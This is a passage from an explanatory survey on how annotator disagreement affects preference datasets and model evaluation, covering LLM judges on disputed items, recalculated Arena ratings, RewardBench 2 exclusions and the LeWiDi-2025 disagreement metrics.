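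They also warn that automated cleaning may remove minority viewpoints. Neither an average reward nor GPT-4o's verdicts would reveal this loss. The HelpSteer2 test prompts come from the same filtered release as the training pairs, so both lack the prompts with the strongest disagreements.

### Judges that pick a winner when people are divided

Many developers use a language model as a judge to compare trained models. Zhang and colleagues tested how such a judge handles disputed items, using the prompt from Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark. The table shows how often the judge picked a winner instead of declaring a tie.

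| How annotators voted | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| No one rejected the majority's choice | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Most called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| They diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| They had significant preferences on both sides | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge could sometimes recognize ties, but it picked a winner about as often when people strongly disagreed as when they agreed. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since a 3–1 vote isn't a tie and the judge was giving its own verdict. It becomes a problem when a developer treats that verdict as what people in general want.

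The judge also favored certain ways of handling disputes. On divided MultiPref pairs in which one response complied with a request and the other refused, it chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. When both responses refused, those that clearly said they couldn't comply lost 71% of comparisons with those that didn't. In a separate test on underspecified prompts, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48 out of 10, compared with 6.94 for requests for clarification.

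Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse whenever any annotator thinks it should, or to ask when a prompt is ambiguous. If the test set uses majority labels, the model could do exactly what the developer intended and still score worse than one trained on majority labels.

Zhang and colleagues propose removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. They tried this on WildBench in three steps:

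1. They took the answers of the five models with the highest WildBench ratings.
2. For each answer, they multiplied their rating model's predicted probabilities of a 1 and a 5.
3. They averaged the results over the five answers to each prompt and reviewed the 50 prompts with the highest averages.

WildBench's judge preferred compliance in every identified dispute over whether to comply or refuse. The clarifying response lost on five of six underspecified prompts where at least one model had asked for clarification. One flagged prompt asked for the hair color, clothes and height of a person at a web link. A refusal that explained the privacy concern scored 7, and a brief one scored 3.

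These results justify reviewing the flagged prompts, but not removing them automatically. Nobody collected human votes on them, and the rating model was only somewhat better than chance at detecting disputes. Removing them would also leave the developer without a test of how the model handles refusals.

Researchers face a similar problem when they choose an LLM judge. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that when an item has several correct ratings, the way researchers collect and combine human ratings affects which judge they select. The choice of judge then affects their conclusions about the models they evaluate.

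### Recalculated Arena ratings

Votes that a developer considers unsafe for training also affect rankings of models. Arena rates models on the Elo scale, on which the chance that model A beats model B is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-(E_A-E_B)/400}}$$

where $E_A$ and $E_B$ are their ratings. This is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. A lead of 50 points means winning 57% of comparisons.

Movva and colleagues recalculated the ratings after flipping the 1,000 votes with the highest values of their refusal feature. Sixteen of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and passed Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places. Newer models with high ratings tended to lose points, which suggests they refused less often.

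Dropping the votes would probably have changed the ratings less than flipping them. Suppose a model wins 50 of 100 comparisons against equally rated opponents, and ten of its losses are votes against a safe refusal. If the developer drops those ten votes, the model wins 50 of 90, which raises its rating by 39 points. If the developer flips them to wins, the model wins 60 of 100, which raises its rating by 70 points.

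The original ratings show which models Arena users prefer, and the recalculated ones show which models do best when a safety policy overrides some of those preferences. Both are useful, so a leaderboard could publish them side by side.

### Dropping items from a test set

A curator can reasonably drop a disputed pair from the training set but keep it in the test set, or do the reverse. Dropping it from training changes the model, and a test can show whether the change helped. Dropping it from the test set only hides how the model behaves on that kind of item. For example, if annotators are divided on a pair about disciplining a pet, the curator could leave it out of training because any single label would be arbitrary, but keep it in the test with its vote share to check that the model isn't too confident. Another pair could be useful in training with a soft label but unsuitable for an accuracy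 test because neither answer is correct.

Malik and colleagues excluded many contested items from RewardBench 2, an accuracy test. They avoided labels based on human or model preferences because these are subjective. For the factuality part, they discarded about 30% of items because GPT-4o and Claude disagreed about which answer was accurate. For the safety part, they left out subjective matters and underspecified requests, among other categories, because people disagree about what a model should do. These choices make the gold labels easier to defend, but a high score doesn't show how a reward model handles the disputes that Zhang and colleagues found.

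This may not matter much for choosing a reward model overall. Across 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.89 with scores on a benchmark of human preferences. But both benchmarks score a model on whether it picks the winning response, so neither tests whether it can predict how divided people are.

The Ties section of RewardBench 2 includes questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether every correct answer gets a higher reward than every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the best- and worst-scoring correct answers. If "red" scores 3, "green" scores 2 and "brown" scores 1.5, the reward model passes the first check but fails the second, because the gap between red and green is larger than the gap between green and brown.

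Ties tests whether a reward model can treat answers as equally good. It doesn't test whether the model recognizes a dispute, since everyone agrees that, for example, red and green are both correct. Ties still measures something that the other parts miss. The reward model with the highest overall score got 81.2 on Ties, and nine of the next 20 models did better. Later tests can easily omit such items. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, excludes all 102 Ties items because they don't fit its evaluation setting.

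### Scoring predictions against the votes

Researchers have also built tests that keep the disagreement. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe a competition called Learning With Disagreements, which covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and natural language inference. In the soft-label task, systems predicted the distribution of votes on each item, and in the perspectivist task, they predicted how a particular annotator would label it. Systems could use the annotator's earlier labels and some demographic information, according to *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), which presents the winning system.

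The organizers had used cross-entropy in earlier years but replaced it because Rizzi and colleagues found in 2024 that it can behave counterintuitively. One drawback is that even a perfect model scores worse on a dataset with more disputes, because a perfect prediction of a 3–2 vote has a cross-entropy of 0.67, while a perfect prediction of a 5–0 vote has a cross-entropy of zero.

| Prediction | Measure | What it calculates |
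|---|---|---|
| Distribution over unordered labels | Manhattan distance | The sum of the differences between predicted and actual vote shares |
| Distribution over a rating scale | Wasserstein distance | How far the predicted votes would have to move along the scale to match the real ones |
| One annotator's label | Error rate | The share of labels predicted wrongly |
| One annotator's rating | Normalized absolute distance | The average error, divided by the length of the scale |

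Half of people rate the joking answer 1 and half rate it 5. A prediction that everyone will rate it 3 has the right average, but its Wasserstein distance from the actual ratings is 2, because every vote would have to move two points. A prediction of the actual split has a distance of zero.

Manhattan distance can favor overconfident predictions when there are few votes. If 90% of people prefer A and five of them vote, the vote is unanimous 59% of the time, so predicting 100% support for A gives the lowest average distance. Cross-entropy would still favor the true figure of 90%. The irony dataset averages about five votes per item, so its Manhattan distance scores may favor overconfident systems.

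The top three systems first predicted individual annotators' labels and then combined them into a distribution. This suggests that annotator-level labels can help even when a developer only wants the vote shares. For the winning system, examples of each annotator's earlier labels helped a lot, while demographics made almost no difference.

Systems' accuracy in predicting individual annotators' labels varied by dataset. For irony, with 506 annotators, the best error rate was 28.9%, compared with 31.6% for always guessing the most common label. For natural language inference, with four annotators, the best error rate was 12.4%, compared with 34.5% for the same baseline. The best systems on that dataset also used the annotators' written explanations, which most preference datasets don't have.

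All the annotators in the test sets also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions for new annotators. It also didn't include preference pairs. The natural language inference data came from the first round of VariErr, before annotators reviewed their own labels and rejected some of their reasons, so a system could get credit for predicting a mistake that the annotator later withdrew.
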